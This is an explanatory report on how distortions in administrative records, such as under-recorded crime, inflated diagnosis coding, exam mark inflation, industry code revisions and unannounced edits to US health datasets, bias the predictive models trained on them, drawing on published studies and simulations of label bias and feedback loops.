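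Inspections can also create an incentive to record too many crimes. HMICFRS found that 2.3 per cent of recorded crimes should not have been on file, and that this often happened in forces that were trying hard to improve. Some staff recorded crimes just in case.

### Insurers paid for diagnoses

Older Americans can get Medicare, the public health insurance programme, directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays plans more for patients with higher risk scores, and each extra recorded diagnosis can raise a patient's score. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend 14 per cent, or $76 billion, more on Medicare Advantage patients in 2026 than if they were in traditional Medicare.

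Diagnosis coding explains only part of this. MedPAC attributes roughly 11 per cent to favourable selection, in which plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. That would happen even if every diagnosis were correct and complete. The rest comes largely from coding intensity, the tendency of plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for similar patients. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) acknowledges that the available data often make it impossible to separate all the causes of favourable selection and coding intensity.

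The size of the coding effect is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. The Alliance campaigns for the plans and has an interest in a low figure, but the analysis was done by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare and pays the plans.

Neither side has an independent measurement of patients' health, such as a doctor's re-examination. Both compare one set of billing records with another, and doctors in traditional Medicare may have less reason to write down every condition. Some of the extra diagnoses could be real illnesses missing from traditional Medicare's records. The government overpays either way, but a developer who wants to predict illness has a harder problem, because the same patient could look sicker in one file than in the other, and both could be wrong.

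### Households and poverty scores

Citizens have a reason to misreport when a score decides who gets help. Colombia scored households on their answers to a questionnaire about living conditions, and those below a cut-off qualified for welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp jump appeared in the number of households exactly at the cut-off. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive. This suggests that local politicians helped produce the false scores, and that families were not simply learning which answers to give.

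Camacho and Conover relied on the shape of the distribution because they had no second set of interviews to compare with the first. This is still good evidence, because real poverty should not change abruptly at whatever line the government chose. But a jump at the line doesn't show which families have false entries, nor does it show false answers that left a family well away from the line.

Some people misreport against their own financial interest. Singh cites research by Martinelli and Parker in which some Mexican households claimed to own goods they lacked, mainly to avoid losing status, even though this made them less likely to receive a cash transfer. An analyst who corrected the data on the assumption that everyone exaggerates their poverty would make these families' records even less accurate.

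### What predicts distortion and what has reduced it

In most of these cases, the person or organisation that makes the entry is also judged or paid on the basis of it, and no outsider sees the event. The size of the reward seems to matter less than these two conditions. Exam marks with no money attached were about double the true figure in Madhya Pradesh, while a payment of $20 per child raised reported vaccination by 5 per cent. This comparison is rough because the records and countries differ so much, but schools and governments that script the news can misreport simply because they want to look successful.

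Formal oversight is a poor guide to whether reported results are accurate. Every school in Madhya Pradesh had an external monitor for the exam, but the monitors rarely entered a classroom. In Andhra Pradesh, Singh found very little evidence that schools with more official inspections cheated less. Distortion also occurs in private schools, where the difference between paper and tablet marks was 3 to 8 points larger than in government schools.

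Distortion has fallen where someone else took over part of the recording, as with outside marking in Grade 8 and the tablets in Andhra Pradesh. Singh also cites an experiment in India by Duflo and colleagues, in which factories' pollution reports became more accurate after a change in how external auditors were assigned. English and Welsh police forces now separate the staff who record crime from those who monitor performance, which one force described to the Office for Statistics Regulation as a "sterile corridor". Many of the forces the Office interviewed also favour a central unit that checks and completes the records. The Metropolitan Police has had such a unit for years without recent improvement, so a unit alone is not enough.

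Another approach is to change how much the entry pays. The US government introduced a new risk model, V28, to limit the extra payments that plans could earn through coding. According to Healthcare Dive, MedPAC's researchers credit V28 for the fall in their estimate since the previous year. The model reduces the payment for extra diagnoses but does not remove any from patients' files.

Improvements can also fade. Sussex Police recorded 94.6 per cent of reported crime in 2016 but only 85.6 per cent in the 2021–22 inspections. A developer who relied on the earlier result would have trusted the later files too much. Singh recommends regular sample surveys by outside organisations to measure the true level and how far the full records have drifted from it.

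Old records are harder to correct. The statistical check that worked in Andhra Pradesh requires each pupil's answer to each question, which schools in Madhya Pradesh did not have to record until 2016–17. School registers from earlier years hold only a mark for each subject, so the check cannot identify which marks are false.

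## What happens when official categories change

Even a complete and truthful record can mislead a model if the meaning of its category has changed since an official made the entry. These classification breaks arise in three ways. Statistical offices periodically revise their lists of categories and publish a guide to the differences. A new computer system or law can change what gets recorded even if the definitions stay the same. And agencies sometimes reword a published dataset without telling anyone. Announced revisions are the easiest to correct for, but the corrections work far better for totals than for individual records, which most models built on administrative data are trained on.

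### A new list of industries

Statistical offices give every firm a code for its industry, and the codes go out of date as the economy changes. Smith and James report in *Changing industrial classification to SIC(2007) at the UK Office for National Statistics* that the UK has changed its list about every 10 to 15 years. Categories for people change too. The US government first issued standard categories for race and ethnicity in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024, according to *A New Playbook*. Since the 1997 revision, people have been able to choose more than one race, so someone with a black mother and a white father could move from one category to two only because the rules changed.

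Sweden's 2007 revision of its industry codes merged some industries and split others. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Three codes, for network operation, radio and television broadcasting, and cable television, became one code for wired telecommunications. The code for recycling metal waste became four codes for dismantling cars, dismantling electrical equipment, dismantling other wrecks, and recovering sorted materials.

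An analyst can convert the three telecoms codes exactly, because all of them lead to the same new code, and the only loss is the distinction between a broadcaster and a cable company. No table can convert the recycling code with certainty, because an old entry doesn't show whether the firm took apart cars or washing machines.

When Sweden introduced its SNI 2007 industry codes, almost half of the country's workplaces were in industries where an old code could map to several new ones and a new code to several old ones, according to Statistics Sweden's *Dokumentation av införandet av SNI 2007*. Just over 90 code numbers appear in both the old and new lists but cover different industries. Only three codes, all for hotels and conference centres, kept both their number and their meaning. A developer who joins files from 2005 and 2010 by code number would therefore mix unrelated industries, and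 the software would give no warning.

### Coding firms twice

Statisticians bridge a break by dual coding, giving each firm both its old and its new code for a while. Sweden did this for about a million workplaces. A program could convert 522,000 of them because their old code had only one successor. Staff coded another 403,000 by hand, using annual reports, websites and administrative records. They did so because the register is public, and a bank may check a firm's industry code before lending to it. For 53,000 workplaces, nearly all of them tiny, they settled for the most common new code. The work took two years and cost 20 million kronor, not counting the cost of adapting each set of statistics. Statistics Sweden then kept both codes up to date until March 2011.

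The UK relied more on software. Its register held about 2.7 million business sites, and a program coded 1.7 million of them from written descriptions of what the business did. If a description was missing or too vague and the old code corresponded to several new ones, ONS chose one of them at random, in the proportions it had seen among the sites already coded.

Dual-coded records let statisticians build a conversion table, which gives the share of each old industry that belongs in each new one. They use it to estimate what earlier totals would have been under the new list:

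estimated total for a new industry = sum of (old industry's total × share that moves to the new one)

Statistics Sweden illustrates the method with invented figures, which could stand for turnover in some earlier year:

| Old industry | Old total | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 30% | 70% | – |
| 2 | 3,000 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 500 | 100% | – | – |
| 4 | 5,000 | – | 90% | 10% |
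| Estimated new total | 10,000 | 1,550 | 6,750 | 1,700 |

New industry A gets 30 per cent of 1,500, 20 per cent of 3,000 and all of 500, which makes 1,550. The total stays at 10,000, so the method moves activity between industries without adding or removing any.

This method is weak because it assumes the shares were the same in earlier years. ONS applied its 2008 shares to every year before 2008, largely because it lacked the resources to recode older versions of the register. If car dismantling was a small part of metal recycling in 1995 and a large part by 2008, the converted figures for 1995 will overstate it. Smith and James add that fixed shares don't show when a single large firm changed industry, so someone has to check the converted series by eye.

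Recoding every firm in the old files would avoid this assumption. Sweden tried this for the years 1990 to 1994 after an earlier revision. It took a lot of work, the series were too short for many uses, and the codes for individual firms were often fairly poor.

### Why individual records are harder

A conversion table gives only the probability that a single record belongs under each new code. Researchers using old British survey files wanted a new occupation code for each person, and ONS gave them a program that picks one at random. If people with an old code split across three new ones in the ratio 60:30:10, the program picks those codes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The totals come out about right, but the program will choose the correct code for only 46 per cent of people (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Giving everyone the most common code would be right 60 per cent of the time,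 but it would assign no one to the other two occupations.

The random method also creates a problem for training models. Because the draw ignores everything else about the person, the three new occupations will have the same average pay, age and health in the converted records, however much they actually differ. A model trained on the full series could learn that the occupations were alike until the revision and then suddenly diverged.

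Europe is revising its industry codes again. The Statistical Office of the Slovak Republic says that national business registers had to adopt the new list, NACE Rev. 2.1, by the end of 2025. The office will keep both old and new codes in its statistical register until the end of 2028, but since January 2026 it has published only the new ones in the reference register of firms and public bodies. A developer who uses only the published codes therefore has no records that carry both. Eurostat's *Use of NACE Rev. 2.1 in European statistics* offers a table of the possible new codes for each old one, but a developer also needs to know how many firms moved to each.

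Official guides for converting old codes to new ones can also be incomplete. In the Swedish register, the official guide omitted 5,196 of the 6,457 combinations of old and new codes that occurred in practice. The omitted combinations accounted for only about 2 per cent of the economic value involved, so they hardly affect national totals. They would have more effect on a model that gives every firm equal weight.

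### Replacing codes with words

Stark and colleagues tried to avoid conversion by replacing each code with its description. They used Swedish registers covering 6.99 million people from 2001 to 2013, and looked up each code in the list for its own year. A program then wrote each person's history as short sentences, such as "In 2006 the person moves from Halmstad to Göteborg." The idea is that a language model has already learned something of the connection between "recycling of metal waste" and "dismantling of car wrecks", which the codes 37100 and 38311 don't show.

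The models had to predict who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, which 13.6 per cent of people did. The researchers trained them on a million histories and tested them on about 350,000 others. They report balanced accuracy and AUPRC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of movers and the share of non-movers that a model identifies correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks movers above non-movers, and a random order would score 0.136.

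| Model | Input | Balanced accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Word frequencies from full history | 0.732 | 0.409 |
| TextCNN | Full history | 0.739 | 0.429 |
| BERT | Full history | 0.730 | 0.461 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Full history | 0.732 | 0.467 |
| TextCNN | Starting profile only | 0.700 | 0.348 |

The same kind of model did worse with only a person's starting profile, so the histories clearly help. The language models, BERT and Qwen3, were somewhat better than the simpler methods at ranking movers but no better on balanced accuracy. Even with Qwen3, most people the model marked as movers stayed where they were.

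However, Stark and colleagues compared different types of model, all trained on text and none on the raw codes, so their results cannot show that words work better than codes. They also did not test how the models perform across the 2007 break. They assigned people to the training and test sets at random, so both sets cover the same years and contain the same mixture of old and new descriptions. They conclude that text is a practical solution to inconsistent coding, but supporting this would take a different experiment, such as training one model on codes and another on text, both from before 2007, and testing them on later years.

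Text descriptions also leave the split categories as uncertain as before, because the old description of a metal recycler is no more detailed than its code. They may also create false events, because the histories list a change of industry as something that happened to the person. If a cable technician's industry was "cable television operation" one year and "wired telecommunications activities" the next, a program comparing the two will record a change even though the technician stayed in the same job. Stark and colleagues describe no step that removes such entries. An earlier Danish model of life histories did not have this problem because its data covered only 2008 to 2015, when the codes stayed the same.

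### When the recording system changes

In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the monthly summaries that American police forces had long sent it. It now accepted data only through the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which requires details of each incident. The FBI's director had approved the change in February 2016, but reporting to the FBI is voluntary, and many forces were not ready.

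The old system typically covered agencies serving 98 per cent of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. For 2021, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Variance Estimation* puts coverage under NIBRS at 65.7 per cent. That figure overstates how complete the data are, because some agencies reported for only part of the year. CNN (2022) reported that 52 per cent of agencies supplied all twelve months and that the police departments of New York and Los Angeles supplied no data.

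The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Generating National Estimates of Crime Using NIBRS Data* acknowledges that participation was too low for the data to be nationally representative. The FBI planned to fill the gap with estimates and publish margins of error. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*, the FBI also intended not to compare the 2021 figures with earlier years. News reports compared them anyway, and CNN reported an estimated 1 per cent fall in violent crime. A change that small is weak evidence that violent crime fell, because the data left out forces serving a third of the population.

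Coverage had recovered to 83 per cent by the end of 2024, so the American files, like the English and Welsh ones, can show a false rise in crime. If crime rates had been constant and the same everywhere, the extra coverage alone would have increased the number of incidents on file by about 26 per cent. A developer can correct for this by counting only forces that reported throughout, but that would leave out New York and Los Angeles.

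A change in the law can have the same effect without any new system. American taxpayers can either list their deductible expenses, including gifts to charity, or subtract a fixed amount called the standard deduction. When Congress raised the fixed amount, far fewer people had a reason to list their gifts. Johnson concludes in *New Data Sources to Improve Federal Statistics* that tax data can no longer show how charitable giving changes over time. The box for gifts on the tax return still means the same thing, so a developer who checked only the definitions would not notice the problem.

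### How much accuracy a model can lose

The best-known measurement of this problem in a working model comes from intensive care. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) used MIMIC-III, a public set of patient records from a Boston hospital that changed its record system in 2008. The public version hides the real dates, so researchers usually mix all the years together when they test a model. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true year of each stay, which let them train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, up to 2012.

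Performance was measured as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For predicting deaths, the score fell by as much as 0.29, which would take even a very good model most of the way to guessing. For predicting the length of a stay, the largest fall was 0.10.

The researchers then combined raw fields into broader clinical measures, so that different codes for a patient's heart rate, for example, counted as the same thing. The worst loss shrank to 0.06 for deaths and 0.03 for length of stay. This suggests that most of the loss came from changes in how staff recorded care, since merging codes could do little about a real change in patients or treatments. However, the results cover only two tasks at one hospital, and the models were of a kind that developers used in 2019.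 A newer model that reads the names of fields might perform better when codes change.

Nestor and colleagues also found that mixing the years consistently made predictions look better than they would be in later use, which is another reason to be cautious about the Swedish scores.

### Edits that nobody announced

Some changes to records are routine corrections. *Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* compared daily copies of patient records over three weeks in April and May 2025. On a typical day, staff changed the personal details of 488 patients, and 118 patients disappeared from the file. The details that changed often included gender, date of birth and race. Even without misconduct, two developers who copied these records a month apart would have somewhat different training data.

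Edits to published datasets are more troubling, because users assume that a file from 2022 will stay as it was. In July 2025 *The Lancet* published a study of such edits by Janet Freilich of Boston University and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School. They took 232 US health datasets that agencies had modified between late January and late March 2025, excluding regularly updated ones, and compared the wording with copies in the Internet Archive. Of these, 114 (49 per cent) had been substantially altered, according to PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*.

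*Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown* (Galvin, 2025) reports that 106 of 114 altered US government health datasets had the word "gender" replaced with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried a note of the change. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) adds that 89 of the alterations affected categories, such as column headings, and about 25 affected descriptive text. One file on veterans' use of health care in 2021 had stayed the same since its publication in 2022, until its "gender" column was renamed "sex" in March 2025.

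The agencies have not explained the edits. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that staff were following an executive order of 20 January 2025, which told federal bodies to use "sex" instead of "gender", and the timing fits. Headlines tended to leave out the study's limits. It covered only datasets modified in those two months, so it does not show that half of all federal health data changed. Many datasets had no archived copy to compare. The researchers checked only the wording, so their work does not show whether any numbers changed too.

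The effect of a new heading depends on what the column contains. A quarter of the altered datasets had used both labels for the same data, so the edit made their descriptions more consistent. In the rest, the new heading may misdescribe the question people answered. Most people would give the same answer to either question, so a model's overall accuracy would probably change very little. The errors would mainly affect transgender people, and a developer studying their health could draw false conclusions from a column that looks normal. With a dated change log, the developer could have seen that the heading had changed.

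### What has happened since

Agencies had also taken whole datasets offline. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed 203 datasets in three weeks. Doctors for America, a campaigning group, and others sued and won, and much of the material came back online. KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* notes that some of it returned with different variables, particularly for gender identity.

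The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) identified about 360 surveys, forms and other collections that lost at least one question on these subjects between January 2025 and January 2026. Agencies made 83 per cent of the removals through requests they classed as "non-substantive", which avoid the usual public consultation. To find a record of these changes, a developer would have to look in the filings of the government's budget office.

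The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) cautions against treating every loss as political, since all administrations end some collections. It counted 28 data products that had ended by July 2026, far fewer than the 3,000 datasets that news reports often cite. It also counted hundreds of continuing datasets that had lost variables. Answers on gender identity disappeared from the Household Pulse Survey's historical files and were back by May 2026, although the survey no longer includes the question. Two people who downloaded data for the same past year at different times could therefore have different columns.

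The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting the gender identity of federal inmates overnight. Nobody had archived earlier versions of the report, so outsiders cannot work out how the bureau reclassified those prisoners.

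## What a model learns from faulty records, in theory and simulation

Missing people, false entries and changed categories all affect a model in the same way, by making the file differ from what happened. The earlier formula for recorded thefts left out false reports, and a fuller version includes them. Let p be the true chance that an event happens to someone, s the chance that officials record it if it happens, and f the chance that the file shows it when it did not happen. A model that fits the records well will predict

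recorded chance = sp + f(1 − p)

The first term covers real events that reached the file, and the second covers false ones.

In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 200 people in each have a certain illness. Doctors record 90 per cent of the cases in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, and make no false diagnoses. The file then holds 180 cases from the first group and 120 from the second, so the model learns a risk of 18 per cent for the first and 12 per cent for the second, although the true risk is 20 per cent in both. As with the bicycle thefts, testing the model on records kept out of training will not reveal the error.

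False positives matter most when the event is rare. If 1 per cent of people are ill, doctors record 90 per cent of real cases, and 2 per cent of healthy people have a false diagnosis, the recorded rate is 2.9 per cent and more than two thirds of the recorded cases are false. If the retest in Madhya Pradesh showed what pupils knew, the official exam data counted at least half of the wrong mathematics answers as correct, a far higher false-positive rate than the 2 per cent in this example.

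Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study the two kinds of error separately. They write γ for the true chance that a person qualifies for something, such as a loan. If earlier decision-makers recognised only a share β of the qualified people in a group, the qualification rate in the data is βγ, which is the formula with s = β and f = 0. If the decision-makers instead recognised all the qualified people but also passed a share β of the unqualified, the rate is (1 − β)γ + β, which is the formula with s = 1 and f = β.

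The recording chance s can combine several steps, because a victim has to report a crime and the police have to accept the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington in which police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain. If half of victims report and police record 90 per cent of the reports, s is 45 per cent, the same as if 90 per cent report and police record half. A model would learn the same thing in both cases, though better police record-keeping could raise s much more in the second.

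### Why more records do not help

A recorded rate of 12 per cent could come from a true rate of 12 per cent with every case recorded, 20 per cent with 60 per cent of cases recorded, or 40 per cent with 30 per cent of cases recorded. The file cannot show which explanation is right, however many records it holds.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) introduces a method for finding areas whose reporting profiles differ from those of otherwise similar areas. This can show an analyst where to look, but according to the paper, an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime. If all the similar areas under-report equally, none of them will stand out.

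Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) point out more generally in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the developer wants to predict. Accurate records of hospital spending can still be a biased label for medical need. In other cases, the label measures the right thing, but less accurately for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Labels can also reflect the prejudices of the people who assign them.

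Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer collects more data to make a model fairer. They used the Adult dataset, a standard extract from 1994 US census data that labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000. They assumed the developer wanted to predict something like skill rather than income, and simulated a true label by changing enough women's labels from low to high to match the men's rate. An algorithm started with ten labelled people and chose up to 200 more, picking those who seemed most likely to improve the model and narrow the gap between the sexes.

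The model was less accurate for men when judged by the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as data came in. But it was less accurate for women when judged by the simulated true labels, and that gap grew. This result assumes that women and men are equally skilled on the measure of interest, and the researchers chose the size of the distortion. A second experiment used labels from real annotators, who had marked 1,471 Twitter posts as offensive or not. It gave a similar result for posts in African American English, but Li and colleagues deliberately took each post's label from the annotator with the largest bias. The experiments therefore show that extra data can widen the true accuracy gap while the measured gap shrinks, but not how often this happens.

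A small independent sample does what a large file cannot. Suppose that the second group in the earlier example is the population of a whole district, and researchers examine a random 500 of its residents. They find 100 who are ill, of whom 60 have a diagnosis on file, and no false diagnoses. They can now estimate s at 60 per cent and solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (recorded chance − f) ÷ (s − f) = 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 per cent

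With 100 ill people in the sample, s could plausibly be from 50 to 70 per cent, which puts the true rate between about 17 and 24 per cent. The developer could estimate the average rate about as precisely from the sample directly, without any formula. Estimating s also lets the developer correct the model's scores for people outside the sample, but only if doctors are equally likely to miss a case throughout the group.

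*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows the value of such a sample with real data. An American health survey asked participants whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes, and also tested their blood. The researchers used data from about 18,000 adults to train a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, weight for height, and race or ethnicity. The model underestimated the risk in every group when checked against a label that also counted the blood tests, and the error was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for white people. The likely reason is that some groups see doctors less often.

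### Rankings and cut-offs

Whether the error matters depends partly on how officials use the scores. The formula equals f + (s − f)p, so if s and f are the same for everyone and s is larger than f, a person with a higher true risk always gets a higher score. A health service that invites the 100 people with the highest scores would then invite the same people as it would with perfect records.

The order can change when recording differs between people. In the two groups above, someone in the second group needs more than 1.5 times the true risk of someone in the first to score higher, because 90 per cent is 1.5 times 60 per cent. The order within each group is still correct, so a developer who checks each group separately will find nothing wrong with the rankings. This may be why official marks in Madhya Pradesh still gave some indication of which schools were ahead while greatly overstating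 what pupils knew.

A fixed cut-off is more fragile because it relies on the level of the score. If the health service invites everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, it will invite people from the first group and none from the second, although their risks are equal. If doctors instead recorded 60 per cent of cases in both groups, the ranking would be right, but everyone would score 12 per cent and nobody would be invited. In the diabetes example, patients generally benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5 per cent, so a model that underestimates risk leaves out people whom a doctor should test.

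In an extreme case, faulty records can lead a bank to refuse loans to an entire group. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank four times what a good one earns, so that it should lend only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If the records hide a quarter of one group's repayments, a model trained on them will estimate no member's chance of repaying at more than 75 per cent, and the bank will reject them all, however reliable they are. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated such errors with American credit scores, treating the original repayment rates as true and lowering those of black borrowers by the same proportion at every score. Even fairly small reductions led a profit-maximising lender to reject every black applicant.

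They also tested fairness rules for lending. Requiring the lender to accept equal shares of both groups prevented total exclusion, and the shares stayed equal when the researchers applied the decisions to the original data. But the lender set higher cut-offs for both white and black applicants. A rule that equalised the rate of mistaken acceptances stopped working, because the false labels had put reliable borrowers among the supposed defaulters. A fairness rule, like the model, can fail if it relies on the part of the data that is wrong.

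### Cases that nobody examined

Many labels exist only because an official decided to look. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an infection. Doctors test 200 patients and find 80 of the infections. A model trained only on the tested patients will learn an infection rate of 40 per cent, when the true rate across the hospital is 10 per cent. If the developer instead counts the untested patients as healthy, the model will learn a rate of 8 per cent, which is too low.

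The second figure is closer here. Medical researchers often choose this method because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to the rest. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) lists models of sepsis and hospital infections that use it. In the formula, s becomes the chance that a doctor tests an ill patient. If doctors are less likely to test one group's ill patients, the model underestimates that group's risk. A hospital that then uses the model's scores to decide whom to test will keep undertesting that group.

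Chang and colleagues also worked out when the ranking stays correct. It does if doctors test the sickest patients first, because the cases they miss are then the milder ones, and patients at higher risk are still more likely to have a positive label. If doctors follow a sign that has little to do with the illness, or one that works for men but not for women, they will miss serious cases too and the ranking will no longer be correct.

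The researchers simulated patients with ten characteristics and a score that determined exactly who was ill. The simulated doctors tested everyone above a certain score, plus a few people at random. When the doctors raised this threshold for the group with more illness, the model became clearly worse at ranking patients in that group than in the other. When they raised it for the group with less illness, ranking accuracy differed between the groups by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when the doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The group had few cases to miss, so the false labels were a small part of the data.

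This result doesn't show whether the lower-risk group gets enough care, because a model can rank patients correctly and still give scores that are far too low. The simulation also assumes that tests are never wrong and that a perfect model could completely separate ill patients from healthy ones, neither of which is true in a hospital.

To see whether testing rates differ in practice, Chang and colleagues examined 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients in Boston. Black patients were less likely to receive seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. Different medical needs could explain some of this gap, so it does not prove that doctors tested Black patients less than equally ill white patients. Testing a few patients at random, as tax agencies audit some returns at random, would help settle the question.

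### When extra information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often give a model every fact they have because they assume it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

Two people might each have two arrests on file, though police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first lives and only a fifth where the second lives. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. People with unusual pasts tend to be closer to the average later. If each moves halfway towards an average of six, the first will commit five more offences and the second eight. But at those arrest rates, the first can expect 2.5 more arrests and the second only 1.6.

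A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. But if a judge reads the score as a risk of crime, it ranks the two people in the wrong order. A model given only the number of past arrests would score them equally, which is also wrong but less so.

If a fact is associated with a higher proxy but a lower true outcome, or the reverse, among people who are alike on everything else the model uses, leaving it out will usually improve predictions of the true outcome. The proof of this rule measures error by the average squared difference and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the added fact. A developer can check the data for the fact's link with the proxy but usually not for its link with the true outcome, so deciding whether to leave it out depends on a judgement about how the records were created.

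More information still helps in the usual way if the proxy differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the facts in the model. The problem comes from errors with a pattern, such as those caused by heavier policing in some districts.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the rule to 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in one American county. They had data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. Including it was better when they assumed that those people offended more, by a large enough margin. The county's records cannot show which assumption is true.

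Their second example is an American company's model that chose patients for extra care by predicting medical costs, although hospitals wanted to find those with the greatest need. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. The researchers trained one model on 150 facts about each patient and another on only 128, without past costs or demographic details such as race. They then counted how many of the chosen patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients however many places were available, and it chose more Black patients. The data were an artificial copy of the original records, made to protect privacy, but chronic diseases are a much more direct measure of the truth than anything in the arrest example.

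Removing race or other personal details can limit the damage from a biased label, but it discards useful information if the label is good, so it is not always the right choice for developers. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues included blood tests in their diabetes label, leaving out race and ethnicity made the model worse. Without them, it estimated some Asian patients' risk at 1.15 per cent, below the cut-off for screening, when their actual rate was close to 2 per cent.

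### Missing people compared with wrong labels

A dataset can leave people out or label them wrongly, and wrong labels may do more harm to a model. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two faults in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by deliberately corrupting seven well-known datasets. In one set of trials, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

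Their main measure is the share of true positives that the model finds in the advantaged group minus the share it finds in the disadvantaged group. A gap of zero means the model finds the same share in both groups. The last column below shows how well a program could use the other facts in the data to tell the groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and groups | Gap in undamaged data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Groups told apart |
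|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, white and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending, white and black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing women from the income data widened the gap about as much as mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. In the employment data, removing the minority made no difference. A model can often make accurate predictions for a group missing from its training data if the facts predict the outcome in the same way for that group as for everyone else, whereas wrong labels teach it a false rule about the group.

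Wrong labels did the most damage where the other facts revealed each person's group. A model that can identify women, even without a column for sex, can learn to give them low scores. If it can't distinguish the groups, the false labels lower everyone's scores and the gap between them changes less. Removing the most revealing facts one at a time also weakened the effect, which fits the finding about medical costs.

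Ceccon and colleagues even suggest that, when a fifth of the labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The evidence is weak. The gap shrank in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation over ten runs.

A larger problem is that the test data were random samples of the original datasets. The reoffending data, for example, rely on justice system records, so any label bias in those records also affects the test. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding errors to data that may already have been faulty. It also doesn't show that coverage gaps in government files are harmless, because a missing record can lead to a wrong label. An analyst who finds no hospital record for a resident, for example, may mark a sick person as healthy.

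### When predictions change the records

So far the recording chance has been fixed, but it can also change in response to the model if officials use the model's output to decide where to look harder. Researchers studied this feedback loop mainly in predictive policing software, which American police forces began using in the 2010s to choose where to patrol.

The best-known simulation is by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*. They used police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and a published algorithm from PredPol, then one of the largest vendors. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the formula. For each square on a map of the city, the predicted crime rate on a given day is

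λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual level of recorded crime. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that fades over time at a rate set by ω. The formula has no term for patrols, so the algorithm treats a crime found because of extra police like any other.

To measure drug use independently of police records, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with an artificial population that matched Oakland's. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When they ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it sent police mainly to places that already had many records. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

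That first result does not depend on feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted a growing difference in crime between the targeted squares and the rest.

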